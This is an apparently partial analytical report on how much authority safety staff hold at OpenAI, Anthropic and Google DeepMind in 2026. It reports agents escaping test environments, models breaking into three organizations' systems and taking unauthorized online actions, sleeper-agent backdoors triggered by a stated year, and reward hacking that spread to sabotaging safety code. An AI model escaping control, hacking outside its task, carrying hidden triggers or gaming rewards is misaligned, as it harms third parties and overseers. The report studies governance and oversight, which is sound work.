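OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. This amount rises automatically with that activity, whereas Superalignment's computing power depended on repeated requests. Because nobody has to request it, a product group cannot easily save money by refusing. But this computing power runs the monitors and does not give safety researchers a budget for their own experiments.

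Two other checks come earlier. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which apparently means employees cannot use a model until it passes. Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes a safety case before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. He said older policies such as the Preparedness Framework had focused on the release of finished models.

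These checks could give safety staff influence before a developer has spent months on a model. But if the people who want the training run also decide whether its safety case is good enough, the safety case may become a form to fill in, as some responsible AI reviews did.

### Altman's essay on limits

On November 30, Altman and Brockman published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they proposed that the industry limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, with companies able to relax the limits as their safety methods improve. They also proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing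 each of a series of capability thresholds.

OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. A lower number is better. OpenAI will publish its progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity.

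OpenAI also proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company acknowledged that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. Two of the three researchers it had dismissed about two months earlier specialized in this problem.

### Three dismissals

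Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on its recent safety measures. Wang had helped lead the safety cases program, which Altman had praised less than three weeks before. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside organization that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He had also studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Balesni had tested models for misalignment and was negotiating with people at other companies about a joint commitment to keep models monitorable.

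A week later they published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. Their accounts of what had happened appear in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) and in separate posts quoted by The Indian Express (2026) and Financial Express.

| Researcher | Reason he or she reports hearing from OpenAI | The researcher's answer |
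|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets | He kept his managers informed, coordinated with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details |
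| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

They also denied leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to follow its models' reasoning.

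OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They did not describe the breach and said they generally kept employment matters private.

Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher can share a document in good faith and still break a rule. The newsletter thezvi points out that a company can have a real grievance that it cannot legally or decently make public, but notes that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history. Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a document he had shared with outsiders. Nobody outside the company can settle the matter without the results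 of the investigation.

OpenAI said its policies were clear, but according to the letter, the company was developing them as the investigation went on. These claims may be about different policies. OpenAI could have had a clear rule on confidential documents for years but no rule on what to tell auditors investigating its escaped agents.

### Why unclear rules are so damaging

Safety teams depend on outside experts more than most corporate functions do. METR could investigate the attack with less reason than an employee to protect OpenAI's reputation. A shared commitment to keep models monitorable requires the companies' researchers to talk to each other. In both cases, useful conversations have to include nonpublic details, and somebody has to judge, often on the same day, which details are acceptable to share.

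Suppose a researcher exchanges 200 messages with an auditor during an investigation, and each has a 0.1% chance that the employer will later consider it a serious violation. The researcher then has about an 18% chance of getting into serious trouble, while a colleague who sends five messages has a 0.5% chance. Unclear rules therefore put the employees who work most with outsiders at the greatest risk. They can reduce that risk by sharing less or leaving the job to someone else, and the auditor may never know what is missing.

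Management may not notice this effect either, because a manager sees fewer leaks and disputes when a team becomes cautious. If trust between safety staff and executives depends on unwritten customs, a reorganization or a new manager can change those customs without anyone announcing it. The three researchers complained that conduct considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next.

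OpenAI needs to protect its secrets because a leaked design could help competitors or attackers, and an outside safety organization may have weaker security than the company. A written rule could allow for this by stating what employees may share without asking, who can approve the rest within hours, and whom to tell about a mistake. The letter asked for such rules. OpenAI replied that it was committed to open debate and outside cooperation, but employees can't tell from a general commitment whether they may send a particular file.

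### David Robinson and learning by trial and error

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned that autumn after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In The Atlantic, he criticized the company's reliance on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, as quoted by The Indian Express. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

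Both can cite the events of 2026. OpenAI tightened the security of its research environments after agents broke out of them, which is the pattern Robinson describes. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times within three weeks. With GPT-6.1 Astra, however, OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and withheld the model before any customer could use it.

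Robinson wants AI developers to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who plan for failures with several independent safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* points out that these fields learned many of their lessons from disasters. AI developers could still adopt those lessons without repeating the disasters. But some failures will be new, and the chance discovery that 1,200 agents could find each other may be one of them.

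Explaining why he left, he said he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but considered this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. Although he had helped write the company's main safety policy, he felt unable to change how it worked.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed Bonta's investigation and that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has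 yet tested these allegations.

He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

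Bonta claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and went ahead with experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If this is true, the safety staff responsible for those policies either did not know about the violations or could not stop them. The complaint's opening pages blame a culture that puts growth first. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta giving the same explanation. This is harder to prove than a decision to overrule a specific warning.

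The lawsuit could help safety staff, because executives now have to consider how an ignored warning would look in court. It could also make the company's lawyers wary of written warnings. Bonta already quotes a statement by current and former OpenAI employees about the danger of losing control of AI. A cautious lawyer might advise colleagues to raise such concerns by phone, which would leave fewer written records for the next investigator and the next head of safety.

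### What the embedded assessors may see

In the same week as the lawsuit, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to its internal models, systems or staff. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company had described outside assessments mainly as a way to check its claims about particular models and their safeguards. The new program also covers training and monitoring. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the four assignments:

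| Organization | Task | Known access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, flagged behavior and records of interventions |
| Goodfire | Analyze models during training to find faults and improve alignment | Its researchers work at OpenAI, mainly for the company's own researchers |
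| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring separately | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | The tests OpenAI conducts after post-training |

Depending on the assignment, assessors may also see source code and intermediate versions of a model and talk to the people who built it. They may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. In the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, OpenAI promised to allow independent assessments of its safety controls. This program partly fulfilled that promise.

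Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* said the program fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assignments were very narrow, only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing.

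OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can use an established process to get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

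Employees on the approved list have a clear indication that they may talk to an assessor, which Korbak says he lacked. But the list makes it harder for other employees to do so. An engineer who has noticed that a monitor fails on certain runs may not be on the list, because nobody expected them to have anything to report. To tell Apollo, the engineer must accept that OpenAI will learn of the contact first, only weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts and confidential information.

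## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and stress-testing team

At OpenAI, the chief executive can make the final decision on a release alone. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires a second person to agree. This is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for faults in the company's own safety methods. The team lacks the officer's formal authority over some of the company's most important decisions, so it has to rely on evidence and argument.

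### What the officer decides

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and expanded the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties in October 2024. The 2024 version also required staff to collect criticism of their safety assessments from colleagues and outside experts. It dropped an earlier plan for the board to approve the tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often.

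Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer six main duties. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the policy gets enough resources, receives reports of violations, proposes changes, and interprets unclear passages.

Much of the decision making now centers on the risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, Anthropic's experts describe what the models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe and how well the safeguards work. They must also explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead.

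| Matter | Who decides | Role of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report and resulting plans | Chief executive and officer | Both receive the decision, the report and internal criticism promptly afterwards |
| Risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Chief executive, officer, board and trust | Both must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | The board consults the trust |
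| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic also consults the board |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to represent Anthropic's public mission, elects some of the company's directors. It gained influence in April 2026, when version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy let it request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, and required regular briefings.

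The officer has a right to sign off, which is more authority than OpenAI's Preparedness team had. But the policy does not say who appoints the officer, who can dismiss him, or what happens if he and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive could quickly replace an officer who refused to sign off, that right would do little to constrain the chief executive.

A second signature also adds more protection if the two people sometimes disagree. Suppose each would recognize and block 60% of dangerous releases. Together they would block 84% if they judge independently, but still only 60% if they always make the same mistakes.

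### How staff report violations

Anthropic's employees can report possible violations of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.

Anthropic must investigate each report promptly and record what it found. The board receives a quarterly update that covers even unfounded reports, and it must hear promptly about any confirmed violation that poses a material safety risk. The policy prohibits retaliation and any agreement that could stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Such restrictions in OpenAI's exit agreements caused a scandal in 2024.

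In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026). This could be the most useful channel for a new safety team, because an engineer who is unsure whether a test was good enough may not want to accuse anyone but can ask before the release.

About once a year, an outside organization checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. Anthropic could pass this review even if the chief executive and the officer approved a bad risk assessment, as long as they did so on time and sent it to the correct people.

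### Two founders in the post

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic and its chief technology officer, was the Responsible Scaling Officer until October 2024. Anthropic then gave the post to Jared Kaplan, another cofounder and the chief science officer. Both men had important jobs in developing the models that the Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to restrain.

A chief science officer understands how the company trains its models and can tell when a test result looks wrong, so he is harder to mislead than a compliance manager would be. Under Aghion and Tirole's theory, this knowledge helps turn his formal right to approve decisions into real authority. Researchers may also accept a delay more readily from someone whose scientific judgment they respect. As a cofounder, he can also speak directly to the chief executive.

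But he is also partly responsible for the research that a delay would interrupt. In the three lines model, he would belong to both the first and second lines, which the European code of practice recommends avoiding. As a cofounder, he presumably also owns many of the company's shares, and since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, he can see every day what investors think of its decisions.

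An outsider in the post would have the opposite problem. A former nuclear regulator might be willing to refuse an approval, but would depend on Kaplan's researchers to explain what was happening. Anthropic could keep a senior scientist as officer and add a full-time deputy who has no research duties and reports separately to the board. Even without a veto, the deputy would be useful because the officer would know that someone else would describe any disagreement to the directors.

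### Shortfalls and changed rules

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and disclosed four shortfalls:

- It completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left some basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model out of some tests.
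- In one area, it had not designed the tests to show that the model was a safe distance from the danger threshold.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, particularly as staff used the time to improve the tests. The missing techniques are more worrying because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. One of these techniques, best-of-N, takes the best of several attempts. If a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, an attacker who can recognize the right answer has an 89% chance of getting it within ten attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

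Anthropic responded to three of the four shortfalls by changing the policy. It extended the interval between tests to six months, clarified when it could change tasks, and noted that it could not yet measure the distance to the threshold with confidence. Some of these changes were sensible, since rushed tests are often bad. But a safety officer loses authority if colleagues learn that the company usually rewrites a rule after breaking it.

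Anthropic also changed rules before they became inconvenient. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests to warn when they were needed, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the company was releasing Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without having fully kept this promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the newer version defined the abilities that would require the fourth level.

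The policy's changelog supports part of this defense. Its March 2025 entry records Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, though only people who read the details would have found it. In mid-May, shortly before the release, Anthropic also stopped requiring the third level's security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. This may be correct, but a company is poorly placed to judge such an argument when it needs to meet the standard within days.

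### The Alignment Stress-Testing team

A few months after its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic created an internal team to test its alignment methods and evaluations as an adversary would, and to demonstrate by experiment how they could fail. Evan Hubinger, who led the team, announced it in January 2024 in a post called *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. The other initial members were Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid.

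The announcement followed the team's first large research project, *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and his coauthors trained models to write secure computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior often survived standard safety training, particularly in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior could teach them to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well in most tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

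The experiment showed that a developer could not assume safety training would remove such behavior. The researchers had put the behavior there themselves, so the result did not show that ordinary training produces it. A product manager who wanted to argue that a model was safe because it had gone through safety training now had to respond to a specific experiment by colleagues.

Starting with research also helped the team avoid the opportunity trap. In early 2024 the team had little to review, because Anthropic had not yet published a full report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. The three researchers could build expertise and a reputation without asking anyone to postpone a release.

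One later project changed how Anthropic trains its models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in other situations. In a test of helping with safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

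The researchers found that if the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this particular setting, it still cheated but generalized less to other bad behavior. Anthropic began using this technique in training Claude. The team did not need a veto because it offered the training staff an easy fix along with its criticism. It might have had more trouble if the only remedy had been to stop training for three months.

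### Reviews of risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with reviews by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Both reviewers agreed with this assessment, but they doubted some of the arguments and evidence and recommended improvements to later reports.

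The review is useful even when reviewers agree with a report's conclusion, because a company can be right about one model for bad reasons that may not hold for the next. For instance, a report might argue that a model is safe because it has never misbehaved in a test. That argument stops working once models can tell when they are being tested. Criticizing it early gives the company time to find better evidence.

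In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which a model could do the work of the company's junior researchers. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would have liked. It therefore published a sabotage risk report for the model instead of relying only on its own judgment about the threshold.

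The current policy requires staff to ask colleagues to check every risk report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. This criticism goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the trust. An internal critic's objection can therefore reach the directors even if both executives reject it.

However, the policy does not name the Alignment Stress-Testing team, so Anthropic could ask other employees for criticism and still comply. Authors may use the criticism to improve the report but do not have to, and the company does not have to publish the criticism. At least 200 employees must receive the complete report, and they can check whether the public version leaves out something important. Before July 2026, the policy promised the complete report to all employees with regular clearance, who now receive a version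 with minimal redactions.

Neither an outside reviewing organization nor the people who work on its review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, a standard that most employees could not meet. A member of the stress-testing team who owns Anthropic shares, for example, would fail it. But the team can learn about a strange result over lunch, months before anyone writes a report. Outsiders can more easily publish an unwelcome conclusion, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR questioned the methods behind the company's risk reports.

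Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded a weakness in a company's reports about itself: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and planned to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

### The end of the unconditional pledge

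In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this promise with plans for Anthropic and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argued that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If the most careful company stops and the others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

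Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that could automate enough AI research to speed up progress dramatically. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

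Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with poor safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and a rival with almost no safeguards both expect to finish such a model in March. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second does not apply because the rival's safeguards are poor. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it is not required to pause.

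The new version therefore makes the Responsible Scaling Officer's job harder. Under the old promise, he could point to missing safeguards and say the company had to wait. Now he may have to persuade the chief executive that waiting is better for the world even if a competitor continues. Nobody can measure whether that is true, so the more optimistic person will usually be able to argue for going ahead.

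Other changes strengthen his position. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because competitors' models pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve, so the two executives cannot make that decision alone. The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and report whether it has met them. It does not treat these goals as firm commitments, but hopes that public deadlines will help safety projects compete for staff and money.

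One of Anthropic's goals was to have an internal system that could get past its filters against chemical and biological weapons as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties for its biological weapons filters. The goal suited a safety team because staff could compare two lists of discovered weaknesses, which they could not do for deception.

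### Three breaches during testing

On July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company found this by reviewing 141,000 test runs. It did not name the organizations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that testers ran the models without their usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. A mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during the institute's own tests. Those testers had given it internet access on purpose.

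A quick check would probably have missed the three breaches. If each happened in a single run, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. A safety team needs automated monitoring to catch such rare events as they happen, and someone with the authority to stop the test.

Anthropic blamed the break-in at three organizations on poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and would do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so the staff who study the models knew of the problem, but the company still did not make its test environments secure enough. The Responsible Scaling Policy may not have helped much here because it concentrates on catastrophes that could threaten humanity or destabilize global systems, and the break-in was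 far less severe.

In August, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also planned an independent review by METR. These steps were disruptive, but the company took them only after its models had left the test environment.

### A six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced the next delay. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

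According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running the models. It was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Like other insiders who join a new function, these employees know the company but may lack expertise in the new work. Anthropic did not say how long they would stay.

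The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Employees may still use the model for safety, alignment and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every 90 days, the wait would take up about 16% of the time between models under Anthropic's rule and at least two-thirds under Amodei's proposed law.

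Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic held back the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another while tests continued. But smaller research projects went on, and the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

The progress lost to the delay is hard to estimate. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR spent several weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week halt would lose as much progress as a 12-week halt the year before. Anthropic's halt was far from complete, so it probably lost less.

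None of these steps followed automatically from the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the delay, in which he writes only that "we" decided to require a higher standard. He doesn't mention the officer or the stress-testing team there, so they may have asked for the delay, supported it or learned about it from him.

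Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic hoped to formalize its voluntary measures over time. The 14-day wait is an experiment announced by the chief executive, so it can end if he loses interest. If it were added to the policy, it would stay in force until the board approved a change, and employees could report a violation if they saw a colleague use a new model too early.

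### Is the delay real, and whom does it help?

Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one group of models and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement.

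The best evidence that something changed is Anthropic's stock market prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Tech Trenches reports that on October 26 the prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented it as an example of responsible leadership, and both descriptions can be accurate.

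The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

Other critics think Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, cofounder of an AI video startup, argued that large developers with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complained that Amodei said a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it.

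A draft bill Anthropic circulated in Washington gives these critics some support. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, and let the government ask a court to stop a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of great damage or many casualties. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic employee said the company would change the passage on state law. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

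Amodei's new proposals would also restrict Anthropic. Regulators could block its training runs and releases, and independent evaluators would work inside the company. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". A rule can help an established company and still protect the public, as expensive safety tests for aircraft do. A legal duty would help the Responsible Scaling Officer because Anthropic could not rewrite it when a competitor caught up.

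Some critics think even stricter rules would not be enough. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. He left before his shares had vested, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a publicity stunt. His resignation alone does not show that Anthropic ignored its safety staff.

Amodei thinks developers can make the risk of disaster very small through careful training, safeguards and a slower pace, and he rejects the idea that its probability is fixed. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. The Alignment Stress-Testing team's original task was close to looking for evidence that Anthropic could not build AI safely, but the policy specifies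 no result from the team that would oblige the company to stop.

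## Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility teams

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the main question about safety staff has been what they can decide. Google's recent history also raises the question of where in a company they should work. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and merged with the Google Brain research group in 2023, builds the company's Gemini models. In April 2024, Google moved responsible AI staff into DeepMind to bring them closer to those models. In August 2026, it told about 90 people at DeepMind that they would move to global affairs, the department responsible for lobbying and public policy.

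### Research teams and review councils

DeepMind has safety research teams, which develop methods and test models, and councils of senior people who review what others propose. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two of the councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, checks research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI Principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind cofounder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, concentrates on extreme risks from powerful future systems.

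Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two more bodies. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of new models. The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers at Google and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term effects of AGI.

| Body | Task | Known authority |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment team | Research on severe risks, tests for dangerous capabilities | No published right over releases |
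| Responsibility and Safety Council | Check work against the AI Principles | Advises; an earlier safety framework also let it approve some plans |
| AGI Safety Council | Guard against extreme risks from future systems | Same as above |
| Launch Review forum | Review new models | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Consider long-term opportunities and risks | Recommends to management and the board |

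The Launch Review forum has the clearest authority to decide, but Google's description omits who sits on it, whether safety staff have a vote, and who can overrule it. The forum would be a much stronger check if a safety researcher had to agree to its decisions than if one simply sat on it with product managers.

### From a test result to a release

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and had revised it three times by April 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The framework is based on Critical Capability Levels, which a model reaches when, without extra protection, it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping people with modest resources carry out a biological attack. The latest version also has lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

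Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new model goes through five steps:

1. Staff identify the risks. They currently track weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control.
2. They assess what the model could do without protections. They do this before the first release outside the company, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.
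3. They add protections, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or securing its weights.
4. They estimate how much risk remains. If the model has reached a Critical level, they also write a safety case.
5. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and only then may Google release the model.

The last step is a right to sign off on releases and, if a model could speed up AI research or undermine human control, on some high-risk uses inside the company. This right does not cover further training. Google must still protect the weights adequately during development, but it decides itself what is adequate.

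Whoever signs off on a release has enough discretion that a cautious reviewer and an impatient one could both follow Google's rules and reach opposite decisions. Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected, since its own release would then add little risk. It also wants protections to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) quotes version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, which listed the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide compliance council as examples of bodies that would "review and approve response plans". That version did not specify which council would handle which case. The 2026 version's review steps refer only to the unnamed governance function.

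A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed the new version for the newsletter frontierrisk in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer thought the framework was better overall, mainly because Google would now act on some dangers earlier and had raised its security standard. But the governance section did not explain who could block a release or what happened when teams disagreed. The reviewer also noted that the document referred to "Google" where earlier versions had said "Google DeepMind". Three months later, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of five leading developers, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lacked clear decision authority.

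Google may have good reasons for the vague wording. It puts its models into many products, so different releases may need different reviewers, and a framework that named a committee would become outdated after the next reorganization. Vague wording is also legally safer under California's SB 53. But it makes it harder for safety staff to tell who decides. Employees at OpenAI can read that the chief executive decides, and those at Anthropic that two people must agree. A Google researcher who wants to contest a release would need internal documents or well-connected colleagues to find out whom to approach.

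### How researchers got involved with Gemini

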